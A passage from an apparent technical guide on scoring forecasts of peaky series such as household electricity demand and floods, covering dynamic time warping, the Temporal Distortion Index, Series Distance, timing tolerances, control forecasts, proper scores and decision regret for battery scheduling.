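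Warping also preserves order, which doesn't suit a household with irregular habits. Suppose a home has a peak of 40 followed two hours later by one of 100, and the forecast has them the other way round. DTW can pair the two large peaks but must then leave both small ones unmatched, which gives an error of 60. Reordering with a tolerance of two hours removes the error. Warping suits a flood wave better, because a delay moves its rise and fall without swapping them.

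### The Temporal Distortion Index

An aligned error does not penalize delays, so it needs a second number that measures how much delay the alignment removed. *Introducing the Temporal Distortion Index to perform a bidimensional analysis* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor and colleagues, 2015) proposed such a number for wind power forecasts, based on the path through the DTW table.

A path along the diagonal pairs each forecast value with the actual value from the same hour. With the actuals listed down the side, a late forecast pushes the path to the right of the diagonal, and an early one pushes it below. The Temporal Distortion Index (TDI) measures how far the path strays from the diagonal. One way to calculate it is to divide the area between the path and the diagonal by the largest possible area, which gives a value from 0 (no distortion) to 1 (maximum distortion).

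For ten hours, measured between the centres of the corner cells, the table is a square with sides of 9, and the largest possible area is half of it, 40.5. The path for Late has to leave the diagonal just before the peak and can return just after it, which encloses an area of 2.5:

| | DTW cost | TDI |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 6% |
| Low | 90 | 0% |
| Mean | 162 | 0% |

The flat forecasts have a perfect TDI because stretching them has no benefit, not because their timing is good. The index is therefore as misleading by itself as the DTW cost.

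TDI can also depend on which of several equally good DTW paths the software picks. Most hours in the example have the value 10 in both series, and DTW can pair them in many ways without adding any error. One of these paths encloses an area of 18.5 instead of 2.5, which would raise Late's TDI from 6 to 46 percent. Software that picks the first path it finds could return either figure. When several paths tie for the lowest total error, the tester should pick the one closest to the diagonal.

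Frías-Paredes and colleagues compare forecasts on two criteria, error and temporal distortion. A forecast that has less of both is better. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much a delay matters to the user. In *The Temporal Distortion Index (TDI)*, Gastón, Frías-Paredes and colleagues (2017) applied the same approach to solar radiation and suggested that timing information could help combine forecasting models and run solar power plants.

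The later paper *Dynamic mean absolute error as new measure for assessing forecasting errors* examines the trade-off between timing and size in wind forecasts and defines a single measure that includes both. A single measure makes it easier to rank many models, but it requires deciding how large an error is as bad as an hour's delay, and a battery operator and an electricity trader are unlikely to agree on that.

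### Series Distance

Ehret and Zehe wanted a timing error in hours that matched the way hydrologists compare flood curves by eye. A pointwise error may compare the rising part of one flood with the falling part of another. Their method, Series Distance, compares rises only with rises and falls only with falls:

1. Choose a threshold and treat each stretch above it as an event, in both series.
2. Match each observed event with at most one forecast event. By default, the two have to overlap or at least touch in time.
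3. Divide the matched events into rises and falls. If one event has more peaks than the other, ignore its smallest dents until the numbers agree.
4. Pair each point on an observed rise with the point that lies the same fraction of the way along the forecast rise. Do the same for the falls.
5. For each pair, record the difference in time and the difference in height.

The result is three scores. The average absolute differences in time and in height give the timing and amplitude errors. The threat score measures whether the events occurred at all:

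$$\text{threat score}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

With a threshold of 50 and a permitted gap of one hour, Late has a threat score of 1, a timing error of one hour and an amplitude error of 0. Low and Mean contain no event to compare, so their threat scores are 0 and their timing and amplitude errors are undefined.

Ehret and Zehe first tried the method on an artificial flood that lasted 17 hours and peaked at 100 cubic metres per second. A forecast with the right shape but shifted by three hours had an RMSE of 13, and one with perfect timing but 50 percent too high had an RMSE of 12. The RMSE doesn't distinguish these faults, while Series Distance assigns the first entirely to timing and the second entirely to amplitude. But once the shift reached 18 hours, the events no longer matched and both Series Distance errors fell to zero, so only the threat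 score revealed the failure.

They then ranked eight forecasts of a small flood on the river Iller in Germany by eye and compared this order with the rankings from several measures. For each measure, they added up the differences in rank. The last row is the average for a random order, which follows from the number of forecasts:

| Measure | Sum of rank differences |
|---|---|
| RMSE | 20 |
| Average error in peak time | 26 |
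| Threat score | 11 |
| Series Distance, amplitude | 14 |
| Series Distance, timing | 16 |
| All three Series Distance scores combined | 3 |
| Random order | 21 |

The RMSE matched the visual ranking no better than chance, and the error in peak time did worse. One forecast had its main peak at exactly the right hour, so its peak-time error was 0, but it almost completely missed a second rise in the river and had a threat score of only 0.3.

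The 3 for the combined scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ehret and Zehe designed the measure, made the visual ranking and chose the weights, which gave the threat score half of the total. They had also altered the forecasts slightly to get a wider range of errors. Crochemore and colleagues provide better evidence from a separate comparison with expert judgement, in which Series Distance came closer to the experts' view of high flows than the standard pointwise measures did.

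In *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations*, Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016) applied an improved version of the method to six years of hourly data from a small Alpine river in Austria. If one curve had a small extra rise and fall, the original version could match every later rise to the wrong one in the other curve. The new version merges small rises and falls step by step and keeps the stage that best balances a close match against little simplification. This reduced the average number of peaks per event from 13 to four.

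Across 123 floods, the simulated rises were 0.2 hours late on average, and the falls were 2.9 hours late. This difference can help someone improve the model, because rainfall mainly shapes the rise of a flood, while the landscape and soil mainly shape its fall. But the median timing error of the falls was zero, so the average reflects a minority of long delays. Seibert and colleagues attribute some of the longest to poor matching.

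The method also needs a good deal of judgement. The team marked the start and end of every flood by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well across different kinds of rivers. They also chose the merging weights by checking which gave matches that looked right.

Including timing errors widened the uncertainty ranges that Seibert and colleagues drew around a simulated flow. Each set of ranges contained 80 percent of the observations. The ranges averaged 8.2 cubic metres per second wide when based on timing and amplitude errors together, and 5.1 when based on ordinary errors alone. They were wider because letting each value move in time as well as in height spread the ranges into neighbouring hours.

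### Training a model on an aligned error

Training on squared error flattens peaks whose timing is uncertain, so an obvious remedy is to train on DTW instead. Neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss, and the minimum in the DTW recursion has sharp corners where the best path changes. A variant called soft-DTW replaces it with a smooth minimum:

$$\text{min}_\gamma(a,b,c)=-\gamma\ln\left(e^{-a/\gamma}+e^{-b/\gamma}+e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

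As $\gamma$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary minimum. With a larger $\gamma$, more of the possible paths influence the loss.

Soft-DTW produces sharp forecasts, but it has the same blind spot as DTW and gives the model little reason to put the peaks in the right place. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) therefore introduced DILATE, a loss that adds a smooth version of the TDI to soft-DTW. It compares networks of the same design, trained on different losses, in six experiments:

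| DILATE compared with training on | Scored by DTW | Scored by TDI |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | better in all six, significantly in five | better in all six, significantly in three |
| Soft-DTW | about equal | significantly better in all six |

A model trained on shape and timing should do well on measures of shape and timing, so a fairer test used two measures that were not part of the loss. One compares steep rises and falls, and the other compares the times at which the series changes abruptly. On the second, models trained with DILATE always did at least as well as those trained with squared error. An extended study, *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021), reports the same pattern with measures from outside the loss.

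More surprisingly, the sharper forecasts did not have clearly higher squared error. A thesis chapter on the method, *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022), describes DILATE as performing equivalently to squared-error training when forecasts are scored by squared error. If the timing of the changes had been highly uncertain, a model that predicted them at full size should have had a higher squared error. The past data in these experiments may have made the timing fairly predictable. If so, the result might not hold for a household whose peaks come at random.

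Recent results are less favourable to DTW. In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Time-R1, to reason in words before forecasting. It learns by trial and error from a reward for good forecasts. The researchers compared four error measures as the basis for this reward, using data on exchange rates, air quality and US shares. Squared error worked best and MAE came second, while DTW and MAPE brought only limited gains. They explain that DTW can weaken accuracy at individual time points and that MAPE is unreliable when values are near zero.

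The study is a poor test of whether DTW improves the shape of a forecast, because it evaluates forecasts mainly by squared error, which favours a model trained on squared error. Exchange rates and share prices are also close to random walks, which no loss function can make predictable. And the DTW reward had no timing term like the one DILATE adds to soft-DTW.

Time-R1's full reward does include credit for the share of real peaks and troughs that the forecast matches within a time window. When Zhou and colleagues removed this credit, squared error rose by 34 and 52 percent on two electricity datasets and by 71 percent on wind data. This suggests that rewarding approximate timing can help when added to squared error, even if an aligned error is a poor replacement for it. Like recall, the credit doesn't penalize false peaks, so it probably needs to be combined with squared error.

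The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The squared error on wind data is 2,316.0214 without the reward for peaks and 2,816.0214 in an unrelated test without time stamps. Two independent runs are very unlikely to match to all four decimal places, so at least one of the figures may be a copying error.

DTW has become more common as a score. *BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for forecasting series with missing values or uneven gaps between readings, reports DTW beside squared error, MAE, MAPE and other measures for eleven datasets. The models TiWeaver and ASTGI had the best average ranks by squared error, while TFMixer came first by DTW. All three were among the strongest overall, so the two measures differed mainly in how they ordered the top models.

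Squared error and DTW cost disagreed more clearly on individual forecasts. In one example from US weather stations, the APN model had a lower squared error than the mTAN model, but mTAN had a lower DTW cost and reproduced several sharp swings better. Over the whole dataset, mTAN's squared error was 24 percent higher than APN's. Yan and colleagues conclude that a low pointwise error doesn't guarantee a realistic shape.

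BITS cannot show whether training on an aligned error helps, because all the models it trained used squared error. Its DTW formula has no band, and it includes no measure like the TDI, so a lower DTW distance could come from swings at the right time or from misplaced swings that the warping lined up. Directional accuracy, which BITS also reports, can help tell these cases apart because it checks whether the forecast and actual values move in the same direction at each step.

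## Choosing, testing and reporting a measure

Grouping, tolerances and alignment reduce the penalty for different errors, so a forecast can score well under one and badly under another. Which penalties to reduce depends on what someone will do with the forecast and how late a predicted peak can be before that action fails.

### How late can the peak be?

Consider a battery that holds 60 units of energy and follows a schedule fixed in advance. If it releases everything in the hour of the forecast peak, it lowers a one-hour peak by 60 units, but only if the timing is exactly right. To cover timing errors of up to $w$ hours in either direction, the operator has to spread the energy over $2w+1$ hours, and the guaranteed reduction falls to $60/(2w+1)$:

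| Timing error covered | 0 | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed reduction of the peak | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8.6 |

An operator who needs to cut the peak by at least 20 units can accept an error of one hour, so the score should have a tolerance of one hour. *Peak Forecasting for Battery-based Energy Optimizations in Campus Microgrids* (2020) uses a similar idea. Its model predicts which $k$ hours of the day will have the highest demand, and the battery discharges in those hours. In a case study of a campus with a 4 MWh battery, this saved $496,320 a year. A larger $k$ makes the chosen hours more likely to include the real peak but leaves less energy for each hour.

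A shop that orders stock once a week needs to know the total demand until the next delivery. It doesn't matter whether a peak comes on Tuesday or Thursday, but a peak just before a delivery instead of just after it can empty the shelves. The periods in the score should therefore run from delivery to delivery. When demand falls in a different period than forecast, the direction matters, because goods that arrive too early take up storage space and late ones lose sales. Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, propose an error measure for spare parts that reflects stock-keeping costs. They object that MAPE and RMSE don't properly account for whether a forecast comes before or after the actual demand.

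No timing tolerance is justified when a trade takes place at a fixed hour. The battery trader in Serafin and Weron's study has to choose the hours for buying and selling a day in advance. If the price peaks an hour later than forecast, the trader still sells at the chosen hour's price, so a score with a tolerance would credit the forecast with a profit the trader never made.

The forecast also has to arrive in time. If a battery takes three hours to charge, a forecast issued one hour before the peak is little use, however accurate it is. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore suggest giving the most weight to forecasts issued just before the decision. Their score also penalizes large revisions from one forecast to the next, because a company may already have placed an order it can't cancel. When they trained a model on this score, its successive forecasts for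 the same hour varied 15.8 percent less. Its squared error rose 3.9 percent one step ahead but fell up to about 6 percent 9 to 12 steps ahead.

### Matching the measure to the use

Once the action is clear, the choice of measure usually follows:

| What the user needs to know | Suitable measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total over a period | Group error, with the user's own periods | Weekly stock order |
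| Whether a peak will come at about a certain time | Peak matching, with timing and height errors | Battery schedule |
| The course of a process that may run late but keeps its order | Alignment, with a separate timing error | Flood wave |
| The value at an exact time | MAE or a scaled error such as MASE | Trade at a fixed hour |

The adjusted error is an alternative to peak matching if the whole profile matters and events may change order, as in a household with irregular habits.

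The table omits MAPE because it suits few uses of a volatile series. Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance*, point out that MAPE assumes that small loads need accurate forecasts and that one large error is no worse than several small ones with the same sum. Both assumptions conflict with the costs in electricity supply, where underestimating a high peak tends to be the most expensive mistake.

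Peak matching also requires deciding how to weigh missed peaks against false ones. Kaas and colleagues link low precision to the risk that a grid operator planning several years ahead will build too much, and low recall to the risk that it will build too little. The F1 score treats precision and recall symmetrically. If a missed peak costs ten times as much as a false alarm, a more informative score is ten times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms.

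*PeakFocus* (2026), a method for forecasting electricity peaks, computes height errors only for forecast peaks that match a real one within the tolerance. This keeps timing errors out of the height score, but a forecast that matches only one of twenty real peaks and gets its height right would have a height error of zero. *PeakFocus* therefore also reports scores that combine the height error with F1.

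### Fix the tolerance first, then show a range

The tester should fix the group length or tolerance before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep widening it until the preferred forecast wins. Also reporting scores for a range of values lets readers find the score for the value that suits their needs and see whether the result depends on one convenient choice.

*Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) matches predicted outages one to one with real ones, within 6, 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours, for outages that affect at least 50,000 customers. It also uses these five windows in a version of MASE for the hours around each real peak, but there they only determine which hours count. The score still compares each hour's forecast with the real value for that same hour, so a peak that is forecast too late can incur the double penalty even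 in the "48-hour" score.

For predictions about public transport, *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) reports the share of predicted times that are within 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes of the truth. It adds a version with partial credit,

$$\max\left(1-\frac{|\text{timing error}|}{c},\,0\right),$$

where $c$ is the tolerance. An error of 30 minutes earns nothing at a tolerance of 30 minutes, half a point at 60 and three quarters at 120. Partial credit avoids the sudden jump from a full hit to a miss and distinguishes between predictions that are all close enough to count.

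A range is most useful with a control beside it. Let the ten hours of the running example repeat, and compare Late with a copy whose peak is at a random hour. Under peak matching, their F1 scores are:

| Tolerance | 0 | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak at a random hour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Late scores 1 from one hour upwards, but its lead over the random copy shrinks from 0.7 to zero. At five hours, every forecast with one peak in ten hours gets a perfect score.

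### Four control forecasts

A lenient measure may also give good scores to forecasts that contain no information about timing. Scoring four controls exactly the same way as the real forecast shows whether it does.

Scoring a **flat forecast** shows whether the measure responds to peaks. If the flat forecast scores as well as the forecast being tested, the groups may be so long that their totals hide the peaks.

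A persistence forecast, issued at the same time as the real one, repeats the latest observed values and so tests whether a forecast can score well by copying. If it does score well, the timing tolerance may be too long for the forecast horizon.

A control that places the **forecast's own peaks at random times** shows how much of the score depends on timing. A simple way to build it is to shift the whole forecast by a random number of steps and move whatever falls off the end back to the start, which preserves the number, height and spacing of the peaks. For a series with a daily pattern, the tester should also try swapping whole days of the forecast. The peaks then stay at their usual hours, so a forecast that beats this control contains information about the particular day.

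**Peaks everywhere** is a forecast with so many peaks that it can't miss one. It exposes measures that don't charge for false alarms.

The next table applies the controls to the running example, again with the ten hours repeating. The group error is the WAPE in groups of five hours, averaged over all starting points. The adjusted error and peak matching have a tolerance of one hour. For "peaks everywhere", a peak every third hour is enough:

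| | MAPE | MAE | Group WAPE | Adjusted MAE | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 99% | 18 | 18.9% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Low (flat) | 9% | 9 | 47.4% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Mean (flat) | 89.1% | 16.2 | 47.4% | 16.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Persistence, issued before hour 1 | 9% | 9 | 47.4% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Persistence, renewed every hour | 99% | 18 | 18.9% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Late's peak at a random hour | 89.1% | 16.2 | 47.4% | 12.6 | 30% | 0.30 |
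| A peak every third hour | 276% | 33 | 110.5% | 21 | 100% | 0.46 |

Under MAPE and MAE, Late scores worse than a copy of itself with a random peak, because the random peak is sometimes exactly right and Late's never is. The group error, the adjusted error and F1 all rank Late above the flat forecasts, the random peak and the peak every third hour. Recall alone doesn't rank Late above the forecast with a peak every third hour, because both catch every real peak.

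A persistence forecast renewed every hour has the same values as Late, so it gets the same scores. If Late were a series of one-hour-ahead forecasts, its perfect F1 would show no improvement over persistence.

The number of peaks also matters. Suppose a forecast matches six of ten real peaks, and each real peak had a 30 percent chance of being matched at random. If the matches are independent, luck alone produces six or more of them 4.7 percent of the time, and four or more 35 percent of the time. In real data, matches are rarely independent, so it is safer to create a thousand random versions of the forecast and report what share of them score at least as well as the original.

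### Putting the tolerance in the question

A probability forecast can express uncertainty about when a peak will occur, which a single curve cannot. Forecasters can then build the timing tolerance into the question, for example by asking "Will demand exceed 80 between 15:00 and 18:00?" If the answer is 70 percent, the battery operator knows that a peak is likely in that window, though the exact hour is uncertain.

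The *Brier score* grades such answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{BS}=(q-o)^2$$

Lower is better. An answer of 70 percent scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if demand exceeds 80 and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ if it doesn't. Over ten days with seven such peaks, the average is

$$\frac{7\times0.09+3\times0.49}{10}=0.21.$$

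Claiming certainty every day would have scored 0.30, and answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. To see why honesty pays in general, let $p$ be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The expected score is then

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest at $q=p$, so the Brier score is proper.

A proper score still needs a control, because someone who knows only that the peak falls in this window on 70 percent of days could also score 0.21. A better forecaster can tell on which days the peak is more likely to fall in the window. If they answer 100 percent on four days and 50 percent on the other six, and the peak falls in the window on all of the four and three of the six, their average score is 0.15.

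The score doesn't reward false certainty because this window is fixed in advance, whereas the tolerance in the FluSight score moved with the outcome.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, prove two results that make such scores easy to construct. First, a proper score remains proper when the tester applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. The transformation can be the total over a window, the highest value in it or the share of hours above a threshold. Second, a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if no weight is negative. The tester can therefore score every three-hour window of the day and average the scores, so that the result no longer depends on where a single window begins.

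A tester who doesn't want to pick a threshold can score the predicted distribution of the highest value in the window. The *continuous ranked probability score* does this by adding up the Brier scores over all possible thresholds. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error. In a window from hour 3 to hour 5, the highest actual value is 100, and the maxima of Late and Low are 100 and 10, so Late would score 0 and Low 90.

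These scores ignore whatever the transformation removes. If it keeps only the highest value, two forecasts with the same distribution for that value get the same score, even if one puts the peak at the start of the window and the other at the end. Pic and colleagues recommend combining several simple scores for this reason.

The forecaster also needs to know how the hours depend on each other. Suppose demand has a 40 percent chance of exceeding 80 in each of three hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance is $1-0.6^3$, or 78 percent. If high demand always lasts for all three hours, the chance is 40 percent. A model that produces separate quantiles for each hour can't distinguish these cases, but with a model that simulates all three hours together, the forecaster can count the share of simulations in which demand exceeds 80 at least once.

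### Scoring the decision itself

If the forecast serves one known decision, the most direct test is to make that decision with each forecast and compare the results. A forecast's *regret* is the difference between its result and the result with perfect information.

Take the battery with 60 units of capacity again, and assume that it starts empty, charges at 20 units an hour, loses no energy and can send any surplus to the grid. The operator wants to minimize the highest net demand, which is household demand plus charging minus discharging. Perfect information would bring it down from 100 to 40. With Low or Mean, the operator has no reason to use the battery, so it stays at 100. With Late, the result depends on how the operator uses the forecast:

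| What the operator does with Late | Highest net demand | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Charges in hours 2 to 4 and releases everything at hour 5 | 120 | 80 |
| Charges in hours 1 to 3 and releases 20 units an hour in hours 4 to 6 | 80 | 40 |
| Charges in hours 1 to 3 and releases everything when demand jumps | 40 | 0 |

The regret with Low or Mean is 60, so the same late forecast can be worse than a flat forecast, better than one, or as good as a perfect one. A cost-based score therefore always evaluates a forecast together with how it is used.

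Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Net Load Error*, turn this test into a general measure for peak demand. They simulate a battery that makes a new plan at every time step, once with the forecast and once with the actual demand. If $l_t$ is the net demand with the forecast, $l_t^*$ the net demand with perfect information and $P$ the price for each unit of a day's peak, the Net Load Error is

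$$P\sum_{\text{days}}\left(\max_t l_t-\max_t l_t^*\right).$$

There is no tolerance to choose, but battery size has a similar effect because a larger battery can usually compensate for bigger timing errors.

*What Is a Good Load Forecast?* (2024), the slides for the same project, compares the Net Load Error with ordinary errors on 15 datasets. The ordinary errors favoured tree-based models on most datasets. The neural networks had more erratic curves and predicted higher peaks, often too high, yet Houben and colleagues cautiously conclude that these networks may predict peaks better under the Net Load Error. They also found that forecasts that were too low led to higher peaks in net demand. These results fit the argument against pointwise errors.

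Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, provide clearer numbers. They model a small grid in Milan with solar panels, a battery and a charging point for electric cars. The battery's schedule is final a day ahead, and the grid connection has to make up for any forecast errors. They trained one set of neural networks on squared error and another on the resulting operating cost, then compared them over 64 days:

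| | Trained on squared error | Trained on cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of the demand forecast | 1.945 kW | 2.408 kW |
| Regret, 40 kW grid connection | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Regret, 18 kW grid connection | 61.4% | 12.0% |

The demand forecast with the 24 percent higher MAE reduced total cost by 3.78 percent with the larger connection and by 30.60 percent with the smaller one, which leaves less room to correct mistakes.

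Most of this result comes from an assumed penalty of €4 for each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand, about 17 times the average purchase price. With the smaller connection, the networks trained on cost reduced unmet demand from 279.4 to 33.5 kWh, avoiding about €984 in penalties. The total saving was only €875, so other costs must have risen slightly. The networks seem to have learned mainly to avoid forecasting too low. Raising an ordinary forecast by a fixed margin might achieve much of the same saving, but none of the eight combinations in the study tests this.

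Training forecasts on cost doesn't always help. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) tested five cost-trained variants on 1,158 days of Indian electricity prices and found that a simple average of three statistical forecasts had lower regret than all of them. The average beat the best variant by about 0.7 percent of the profit possible with perfect information.

They also give a small example in which a lower error leads to a worse decision. A battery without energy losses can buy one unit in the first period and sell it in the second, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecasts are 7 and 14. The predicted price difference of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns $10-5-4=1$. Suppose the operator knows that prices can't legally exceed 10 and lowers the second forecast to 10. The mean squared error falls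 from 10 to 2, but the predicted difference is now only 3, so the battery doesn't trade and earns nothing. Mukherjee and Panda show that for such a battery, an error in the general price level costs little or nothing, while an error in the shape of the daily curve can cost money directly.

### How often do error and cost disagree?

The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate forecasts earn more money. *A comprehensive evaluation of prediction techniques* compares five forecasting methods for controlling energy storage in buildings. The method with the lowest squared error also earned the most, but the other methods ranked differently on error than on earnings. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation between improvements in accuracy and trading results in one European electricity market, and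 a more visible one in two other markets.

Koponen and colleagues tested how well different error measures predict the savings from home batteries. They simulated 500 Finnish customers, each with a 6 kWh battery and eleven forecasts of varying accuracy, and fitted a line relating each measure to the percentage saved. The average distance from the line was 1.62 percentage points for MAE and 1.63 for RMSE. An MAE calculated from only the twelve monthly peaks, out of 8,760 hours in the year, was almost as good, at 1.70. MAPE appeared to do best, at 1.25, but the researchers could compute it for only 1,310 of the 5,500 cases, so the comparison makes it look better than it is.

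This test can't show whether a measure with a tolerance would have done better. The eleven forecasts for each customer had the same errors, multiplied by factors from 0 to 2, so timing never varied independently of size, and no competing forecast had a realistic but late peak.

Costs are also a noisy basis for comparison. Koponen and colleagues simulated the cost of forecast errors on the Nordic electricity market over four years and found that most of the cost came from errors during a few price spikes. Two equally good forecasts could therefore have very different costs by luck. With a good forecast, errors cost an average of only €0.53 per house a year, so a better one would have saved little for that use.

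A cost-based test needs controls. *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026) compares four versions of a small grid: one without a battery, one with a battery run without a forecast, one with a battery run using a forecast, and one with a battery run using a perfect forecast. The forecast's contribution is the difference between the second and third cases, since comparing the third with the first would also include the benefit of having a battery. The study treats its demand forecast's MAPE of 126 percent at 12 hours with caution, but the forecast also had a larger squared error than a constant forecast equal to the mean.

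Serafin and Weron included a trader with perfect knowledge of prices, one who assumed that yesterday's price differences would recur, and one who always traded at the hours that had been cheapest and most expensive on average. The models trained on symmetric percentage error were consistently among the worst. In 2021, trading on some ordinary models' forecasts earned more per trade than trading with perfect knowledge. Perfect knowledge sets an upper limit on earnings only if the trading rule makes the best use of it, and this rule could be set to accept any price difference above €50, although each use of the battery cost €100. A trader who correctly foresaw a difference of €55 would trade and lose €45, while one who forecast a difference below €50 would stay out.

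### What to report

No single number covers accuracy, timing and usefulness. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) makes this argument about long-term forecasting, where researchers often compare models by tiny differences in average squared and absolute error on the same few datasets. It proposes judging forecasts by how close they are to the observed values, how well they preserve structure such as trends and seasonal patterns, and how useful they are for decisions. It also recommends reporting errors for each forecast window separately, because an average can hide the conditions under which a model fails.

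Some of their advice should be applied carefully to volatile series. They argue that a large error in a window with an abrupt change may reflect an irregular series rather than a bad model, and that a forecast that smooths over isolated outliers can be the better one. But for a household or a spare-parts warehouse, those outliers may be the reason for forecasting. An analyst who decides afterwards which peaks were irregular can also excuse any miss, so the rules for separating windows should be fixed in advance, like the tolerance.

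A short table is enough to report a result so that others can judge it. For Late, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Schedule a battery that must cut the peak by at least 20 units |
| Forecast | Issued before hour 1 for the next ten hours |
| Definition of a peak | Unbroken run of hours above 50, timed at its highest hour |
| Measure, chosen in advance | One-to-one peak matching with a tolerance of one hour |
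| Result | F1 of 1; peak one hour late, height exact |
| Other tolerances | F1 of 0 without a tolerance, 1 at one hour or more |
| Controls | Flat 0, persistence issued before hour 1 0, random peak 0.30, peak every third hour 0.46 |
| Pointwise error | MAE of 18, against 9 for Low and 16.2 for Mean |
| Result of the decision | Highest net demand of 80 if the battery discharges over hours 4 to 6, against 100 without a battery and 40 with perfect information |
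| Evidence | One peak, so a random forecast would do as well 30 percent of the time |
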